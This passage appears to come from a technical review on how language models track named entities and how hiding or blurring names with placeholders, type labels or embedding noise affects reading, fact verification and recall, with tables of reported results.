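To find out why, Zhang and colleagues took the entity that connects the two facts, Bob in the example, and replaced the model's representation of it with one from a different fact that also led to Bob. This usually ruined the answer early in training but not later, so the model had come to represent Bob in much the same way in different contexts. It improved on new questions at about the same time, which suggests that consistent representations help a model combine facts.

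In the remaining failures, the model still represented Bob correctly in its lower layers, but its upper layers couldn't use that representation to find Paris. The upper layers hadn't been trained to look up these facts, because for a single fact the lower layers had already found the answer and the upper layers only had to turn it into a word.

To fix this, the researchers ran the text through the same layers twice, so that the layers that looked up the first fact could also look up the second. Accuracy on questions with an unpractised second fact rose from near chance to 97% if the first fact had appeared in other two-step questions, and to 84% if it had not. With facts from a real database written as sentences, the figures were 79% and 66%.

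These facts came from training, not from a text the model was given, so the failure isn't direct evidence about how models track Ann and Bob in a story. Feng and Steinhardt tested a closer case, in which a text stated where two people lived and the question added which colour the resident of each city liked. LLaMA-65B chose the right colour about three-quarters of the time. Swapping one set of tags lowered this to about a quarter, and swapping both sets restored it. A large model can evidently use a link from the text in a further step, although less reliably than it can repeat the link.

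The result from the small transformers suggests another reason a model might fail a renaming test. The model may keep a renamed character's identity stable but still fail at a later step because it was trained on that step only with other material. In work on causal questions, Yu considered the similar explanation that models still hold the necessary information after renaming but misread it.

### Rare names and longer stories

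The experiments on binding used names that are unusually easy for a model. Feng and Steinhardt and Dai and colleagues chose single-token names, as did Bogdan and Lindsey for their lists. "Velmira" or a random string usually takes several tokens, and it's unclear which of them would carry the tag. Feng and Steinhardt found that the token just after a name also carries its tag, so the mechanism isn't limited to one token. But tags estimated from texts with sentence-long descriptions instead of countries worked poorly, with 47% accuracy compared with 33% for guessing. The estimation method may be to blame, because it assumed that the information was in one place.

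Some indirect evidence suggests that familiar names aren't necessary. A label like "Box Z" has hardly more content than a placeholder, yet models keep track of such boxes. The tags also carry over from people to coloured shapes. If a tag is separate from the word it marks, a rare name should mainly make the word harder to recognise and reproduce, and should do less to weaken the link between the name and its role.

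Researchers could test this on a story that a model interprets correctly with common names but not with rare ones. They would transfer only the tags from the first version to the second. If the model then answered correctly, the rare names had probably disrupted the binding. If it didn't, the model may have had trouble with the strings themselves or with a later step. The transfer would have to exclude the answer, which could otherwise restore accuracy without repairing the binding.

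Generalizing from these lists to long stories is a bigger leap than generalizing to rare names. Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the wording of each statement and got the same results, but each person in their texts still appears once and has one object throughout. In the story about the novel, Emily and Daniel are both linked to the same book, which changes hands twice. A tag shared by all three would show that they belong to the same event, but not who had the book on Wednesday. To track that, the model must identify which of them is the borrower and update the record when he returns the book. A novel also refers to the same person by pronouns, titles and nicknames, sometimes hundreds of times, and none of these experiments shows how a model keeps a single tag for all those references.

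Models that reason in writing may not have to do all of this at once. QwQ-32B adjusted its representations of renamed actions over thousands of tokens of reasoning, while most binding experiments allow only an immediate answer. A reasoning model can also rewrite a difficult sentence. Bogdan and Lindsey point out that it will often split the sentence about Alice and Bob into separate statements, "Alice prepares food" and "Bob consumes food", which even weaker models handle well.

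## Training and prompting methods that hide names

Training can teach a model to rely on names. BERT, for example, learned from TriviaQA to look for a familiar name of the right kind. Hiding the names removes that shortcut. Engineers hid names long before large language models, mostly because they had too little data. Researchers now do it to make a model rely on the text it is given.

### Slots in early language systems

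Delexicalisation means replacing specific words with placeholders before training or testing a model. It was used early in parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. According to *Parsing Natural Language Sentences by Semi-supervised Methods* (2015), Zeman and Resnik had the idea in 2008, when they trained a parser on Danish sentences and tested it on Swedish ones. A delexicalised parser works from grammatical categories such as noun and verb instead of words, so a change of language affects it less.

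Programs that write text used the same idea. Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015), in *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, built a generator that answered questions about restaurants and hotels in San Francisco, using only about 5,000 example replies for each subject. They replaced each name, price range or type of food with a token for its slot, as in "I am looking for a FOOD restaurant", an example from *Relevance of Unsupervised Metrics in Task-Oriented Dialogue for Evaluating Natural Language Generation* (2017). The model then learned the same sentence from replies about Thai and Italian food, and a final step put the real values back.

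Slots also made some mistakes easy to count. The generator wrote several candidate replies, and Wen and colleagues penalised each one by

error rate = (missing slots + redundant slots) / slots required.

A reply that should give a name, a food and a price but omits the price has an error rate of one third.

Delexicalisation fails when a program can't find a value in the text or puts it back in the wrong form. In *Generalising Multilingual Concept-to-Text NLG with Language Agnostic Delexicalisation*, Zhou and Lampouras (2021) give the example of a leader listed as "t.s. thakur" in the input facts but written "t s thakur" in the matching sentence, so an exact search misses the name. In Russian, the word for India needs a different ending after "in", but simple restoration inserts the dictionary form. Zhou and Lampouras trained a second model to adjust the restored values. It changed 20% of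 them in English and 66% in Russian, though it also turned "atatürk monument" into "atat erk monument".

### One claim under four treatments

In fact verification, a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification* (Suntwal, Paul and colleagues, 2019) reports that 31 of the 34 statements containing the phrase "American Author" had the same correct label. A model could learn to give that label whenever it saw the phrase, which wouldn't help it with claims about science.

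They compared several ways of hiding such clues. The table shows a claim and the relevant part of its evidence.

| Treatment | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | With Singapore Airlines, the Airbus A380 entered commercial service | entered commercial service on 25 October 2007 with Singapore Airlines |
| Deletion | With, the entered commercial service | entered commercial service on with |
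| Type labels | With organization, the miscellaneous entered commercial service | entered commercial service on date with organization |
| Matching labels | With organization-c1, the misc-c1 entered commercial service | entered commercial service on date-e2 with organization-c1 |

In the last row, "c" marks an entity that appears in the claim, and "e" marks one that appears only in the evidence. The two occurrences of organization-c1 show that the claim and the evidence concern the same airline. With plain type labels, the evidence could be about any airline.

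The researchers trained a small model from 2016 on one of two datasets, FEVER or the Fake News Challenge, and tested it on both. The table leaves out the results for the model trained and tested on the Fake News Challenge.

| Treatment | FEVER to FEVER (%) | FEVER to Fake News (%) | Fake News to FEVER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.4 | 48.9 | about 41.2 |
| Deletion | 75.3 | 40.2 | 33.3 |
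| Type labels | 76.2 | 46.3 | 35.7 |
| Matching labels | 82.3 | 53.6 | 46.5 |
| Matching labels for other words too | 75.3 | 46.7 | 51.8 |

The approximate figure is based on the 10.6-point gain that Suntwal and colleagues report for the last treatment. Scores on the Fake News Challenge may use that contest's own weighting, so comparing figures within a column is safer than comparing them across a row.

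Within FEVER, type labels lowered the score by 7.2 points, and matching labels recovered 6.1 of them. So the model used names there mostly to tell whether two mentions referred to the same thing, and it needed to know little else about an entity such as Singapore Airlines. The researchers write that all their masking methods helped across datasets, but plain type labels did worse than the original words in both directions, and only labels that kept identity did better.

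The method in the last row also replaces many ordinary nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with broad categories, so that "entered" becomes "motion-c1". It gave the best result in one direction but scored 6.9 points lower than matching labels in the other. The best amount to hide evidently depends on the data.

The program that assigns the labels can also make mistakes. In one case, it recognised "Airbus A380" in the claim but missed "A380" in the evidence, so the model couldn't match the two mentions of the aircraft.

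### Pretraining on numbered placeholders

Yan and colleagues tried a milder form of hiding on SpanBERT, which they had found to be the most robust of their three models. They pretrained it for another 8,000 steps, hiding whole entities and having the model restore them. Its score on TriviaQA with random strings as names rose from 51.9 to 55.5, while its score on the original SQuAD questions fell from 86.8 to 86.0. Some of the gains weren't statistically significant. The model still learned names, because it was trained to restore them. They suggest that the extra pretraining helped by giving the model practice with a wider variety of names.

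In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) used a program to replace names of people, places, organisations, products and events in the pretraining text with a type and a number, such as PERSON184. A name kept its number throughout a document, but the same number could stand for a different name in the next one, much as with the shuffled markers in the CNN articles of 2015. They kept dates and quantities because a text makes little sense without them. When someone uses the model, the same program hides the names in the question and any supporting text, and restores them in the answer.

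The program missed an estimated 10–13% of mentions, based on a hand check of 50 documents. It also gave "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different numbers.

The researchers trained models in pairs, one on the original text and one on the placeholder version. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and were trained on up to 20 billion tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned both models in each pair for each test. The table shows a pair with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens.

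| Test | Original text | Placeholder text |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, passage supplied | 47.7 | 53.8 |
| FEVER, evidence supplied | 84.1 | 93.9 |
| Natural Questions, passages from a search | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA, passages from a search | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| FEVER, evidence from a search | 79.6 | 84.2 |
| SQuAD, no passage | 24.7 | 1.1 |
| LAMA (simple facts), no supporting text | 27.3 | 2.1 |

The placeholder model used supplied evidence better but could recall almost nothing. Cohen and colleagues report relative gains of 20–25% with passages found by search. This roughly matches the results on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but the gain on FEVER was only 6%.

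The test itself causes some of the loss of recall, because nobody can answer a question about PERSON74 without a text. Using real names in the question would be fairer. The paper lists an average of 2.9% for a similar model both with and without placeholders in the question, which suggests that the model does lack the knowledge. But the two figures are identical, so they may not come from separate measurements.

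As controls, the researchers trained other models on text with random tokens hidden, or with each name replaced by a random name of the same type, which broke the link between mentions of one entity. On Natural Questions with searched passages, these models scored 36.9 and 38.1, little better than the standard model's 35.7 and well below the 44.9 reached with consistent labels. Disturbing the names therefore isn't enough to produce the gains, and consistent labels seem to matter in pretraining as they did in fact verification.

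The placeholder models may also have done better because their answers were easier to write. PERSON184 is a single token, so a model can't copy only part of it, and a passage contains a limited number of such labels to choose from. Fine-tuning the standard models on placeholders too would show how much this contributes. Accuracy also rose from 73.7% to 79.2% on PIQA, a test of everyday physics. Easier answers can't explain that gain, because PIQA questions seldom contain names. A small model that doesn't have to memorise names may have more capacity to learn other things.

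In one of the paper's examples, the placeholder model gave the right answer without the evidence it needed. The claim is that the actor who played Jack in *Titanic* was born in Los Angeles. The standard model wrongly labeled the evidence insufficient, while the placeholder model correctly labeled the claim true. But the program had replaced Jack Dawson with PERSON286 in the evidence and left "Jack" unchanged in the claim, so nothing in the text connected the two.

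These models are small and had little training by current standards. The researchers acknowledge that it is an open question whether the gains would hold in a model trained on trillions of tokens.

### Invariance built into the network

Placeholder training encourages a model to treat names alike but doesn't guarantee it. Işık and Li's altered transformer does guarantee it, because it never learns separate representations for interchangeable symbols. It makes one copy of the input for each symbol, so the formula "(a or b) and not c" gets three copies.

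| Copy | What the network processes |
|---|---|
| For a | (this or other) and not other |
| For b | (other or this) and not other |
| For c | (other or other) and not this |

The same layers process every copy. The copy for a doesn't distinguish b from c, so the network also builds a shared view. Where a symbol appears, this view keeps the activations from that symbol's own copy, and at every other position it averages the activations from all the copies. Each copy can use attention to get information from the shared view about how the symbols relate to one another.

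To choose the next word of its answer, the network scores the possible words. For a word with a fixed meaning, such as "and", it averages the scores from all the copies. For the symbol "a", it takes the score from the copy for "a".

Renaming a to d changes only the label on the first copy. All copies share the same weights, and an average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the answer stays the same except for the name. Adding a new symbol means adding another copy, which requires no new training.

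Işık and Li trained the model on formulas with up to five symbols and tested it with up to ten. One task was to find true or false values that satisfy a formula. The other was to describe a sequence that fits formulas about events over time. The model scored 95.1% on the first task and 90.5% on the second, compared with 72.4% and 84.1% without the shared view. On the first task, it beat even an ordinary transformer that was also trained on the larger numbers of symbols. On the second, the methods did about equally well, probably because reasoning about time was the harder part.

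The design also prevents the model from relying on a fixed order of symbols. When the researchers renamed the training symbols so that they always first appeared in the answers in the same order, an ordinary transformer's score on normal formulas dropped from 95.6% to 41.6%, while the invariant model scored 98.0%. An ordinary transformer trained with varied renaming reached 93.9%, so varied renaming can achieve much of the same benefit.

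Perfect consistency also isn't the same as accuracy. Işık and Li measure consistency by renaming a formula in every possible way, translating the answers back and counting how many different ones remain. If U is the number of different answers and P the number of versions,

consistency = 1 − (U − 1) / (P − 1).

The invariant model always scores 100%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 1.0% on formulas with five symbols, although it solved 99.7% of the formulas in that test set correctly. A formula can have many solutions, and GPT-5.2 evidently found a different correct one almost every time. The equation f(p(x)) = p(f(x)) is a fair test of correctness only if the question has a single right answer.

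The computation required grows with the number of copies, so a program with hundreds of variables would be impractical to process. The network also can't produce a name that isn't in its input, which rules out most programming. In ordinary prose, treating names as interchangeable would discard the clues they give about gender.

An existing model can adopt part of the design. Işık and Li took such a model, used its representations of two symbols to stand for "this" and "other", and trained it a little further. On formulas about time, the converted model matched one built that way from the start after one round of training. But the conversion left out the shared view, so on the first task the converted model scored only 70.1% on the larger test, far below the full design.

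### Placeholders in the prompt

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can change the prompt. In *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" and asked whether, in that context, Gates was Microsoft's founder or a visitor. It answered "founder", which is true but not stated in the sentence.

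The method replaces both names with placeholders and adds a short definition. In this definition, the person could be Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos or Steve Jobs, and the company could be Google, Microsoft or Meta. GPT-3.5 then answered "visitor". The lists show what kind of entity each placeholder stands for without identifying one person. The model generates the similar names, and a program shuffles each list so that Gates and Microsoft don't always appear in the same position.

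Wang and colleagues tested this on texts that conflicted with what the model remembered. On reading questions, it gave up to 20.5 points more exact answers than the best of the other prompts they tried. They also measured the memorisation ratio,

R = m / (m + t),

where m is how often the model gives the remembered answer and t how often it gives the one in the text.

Removing the definitions brought the memorisation ratio (R) down to zero on relation extraction, but the F1 score fell from 71.8 to 37.9. The model no longer relied on memory, but it often couldn't identify the relation. Some relations depend on the type of entity. For example, being born in a city and being born in a country count as different relations. A low memorisation ratio alone is therefore weak evidence that a model is reading well. Deliberately misleading texts also favour any method that suppresses memory, whereas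 in ordinary documents what the model remembers is more often true.

In conversation, a model given a fact, such as who wrote *Game of Thrones*, may similarly ignore it in favour of something it learned in training. Sheikhi, Huang and Zaïane (2025), in *Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks*, had a language model replace the names in both the conversation and the supplied facts with labels such as "Person1". A language model can match "RDJ" to Robert Downey Jr., which simpler programs often fail to do. Another model then checked whether each reply contained the entity that completed the fact.

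| Model | Real names | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 76.0 | 76.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 84.8 | 89.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 83.9 | 88.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 86.6 | 90.1 |
| QwQ 32B | 85.2 | 91.2 |

The labels helped all the models, though they barely helped the smallest. Scores on an automatic measure of how natural the replies sounded fell by up to 3.5 points for some models and rose slightly for others, including QwQ.

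More detailed instructions raised the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 84.8 to 87.0 with the real names, about half the gain from labels. Scoring may account for some of the rest. The F1 score compares words, so a reply that shortens a long name loses credit, which can't happen with a one-word label like "Person1".

### Blurring a name instead of removing it

A method can also weaken a name's influence without hiding the name entirely. Before a model processes a word, it converts the word into a list of numbers called an embedding. During training, Wang and colleagues replaced each name's embedding with a random point among the embeddings of its nearest neighbours. For Bill Gates, the replacement might keep what he shares with Steve Jobs and Jeff Bezos but lose what is particular to him.

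Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025), in *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, add noise instead. For each token of a name, the model learns an average m and a spread s, draws a random number e, and computes a noisy embedding z = m + s × e. It then mixes this with the original embedding x:

new embedding = ½x + ½z.

Words outside the names keep their original embeddings. During training, a penalty grows as z differs more from pure noise, which encourages the model to keep only information about the name that helps it identify relations. The even mix worked best of the proportions the researchers tried.

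They tested this on TACRED and on BioRED, a biomedical dataset, using the original entities and then new ones that hadn't appeared in training. The table shows F1 scores for the model LUKE.

| Method | TACRED, original | TACRED, new | BioRED, original | BioRED, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1 | 63.8 | 56.9 | 51.8 |
| Placeholder for each name | 63.6 | 61.7 | 53.2 | 40.2 |
| Random names in training | 66.6 | 60.3 | 56.2 | 46.7 |
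| Blending with neighbours | 68.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 | 53.4 |
| Adding noise | 70.4 | 66.5 | 61.2 | 58.7 |

Placeholders made TACRED scores almost equal with original and new names, but only by lowering both. The noisy version did better with new names and lost less than a point with the original ones. On BioRED, where the name of a gene or chemical can be a useful clue, the noisy version beat placeholders by 18.5 points with new names.

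The ranking of these methods isn't settled. When RoBERTa replaced LUKE, blending with neighbours did as well as noise on new names. Training on random names lowered LUKE's score on new names here, but Wang and colleagues found that it raised RoBERTa's score on a similar test from 62.3 to 65.8.

Mensah and colleagues also interpret a small spread as a sign that the model relies more on a name. When the names in a financial dataset were replaced, the share of LUKE's test items in the lowest range of spread rose from 4.6% to 13.2%. The spread might have been expected to increase, because the model knows less about the new names. It may therefore not be a dependable measure of what the model knows. The researchers add that their method doesn't easily extend to large language models.

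### When the answer depends on the name

Cohen and colleagues measured the trade-off by replacing only some of the names their program found. The table gives average scores for models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 billion tokens.

| Names replaced | Factual questions with text | Commonsense questions | Factual questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1 | 55.6 | 34.1 |
| 50% | 44.5 | 55.9 | 20.9 |
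| 75% | 47.3 | 58.4 | 9.0 |
| 100% | 48.1 | 60.8 | 2.9 |

Replacing half of the names lowered recall by 13.2 points and raised the reading score by only 1.4. Training a standard model further on placeholder text worked better. Its reading score rose by 3.7 points, from 43.1 to 46.8, and its recall fell by only 5.6, from 34.1 to 28.5. Some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the placeholders. Yu's paired training on causal questions also kept the everyday wording alongside the placeholders.

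Hiding names makes most sense when the text contains the whole answer, as when a system checks whether a report supports a claim. If a search finds no useful text, a model that can't see the names has little else to answer from. Cohen and colleagues' placeholder model declined to answer 19% of the Natural Questions items when given passages found by search, compared with 11% for the standard model. Declining more often is useful in a tool that checks documents, but it is a drawback when people want to look up well-known facts.

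Many real tasks require a system to work out who does what and also to use what it knows about the entities named. It can do these in separate steps. When analyzing a takeover, for example, it could use placeholders to work out who is buying whom, then restore the names to judge the price. A famous name could still distract it in the second step, but the roles would already be fixed.
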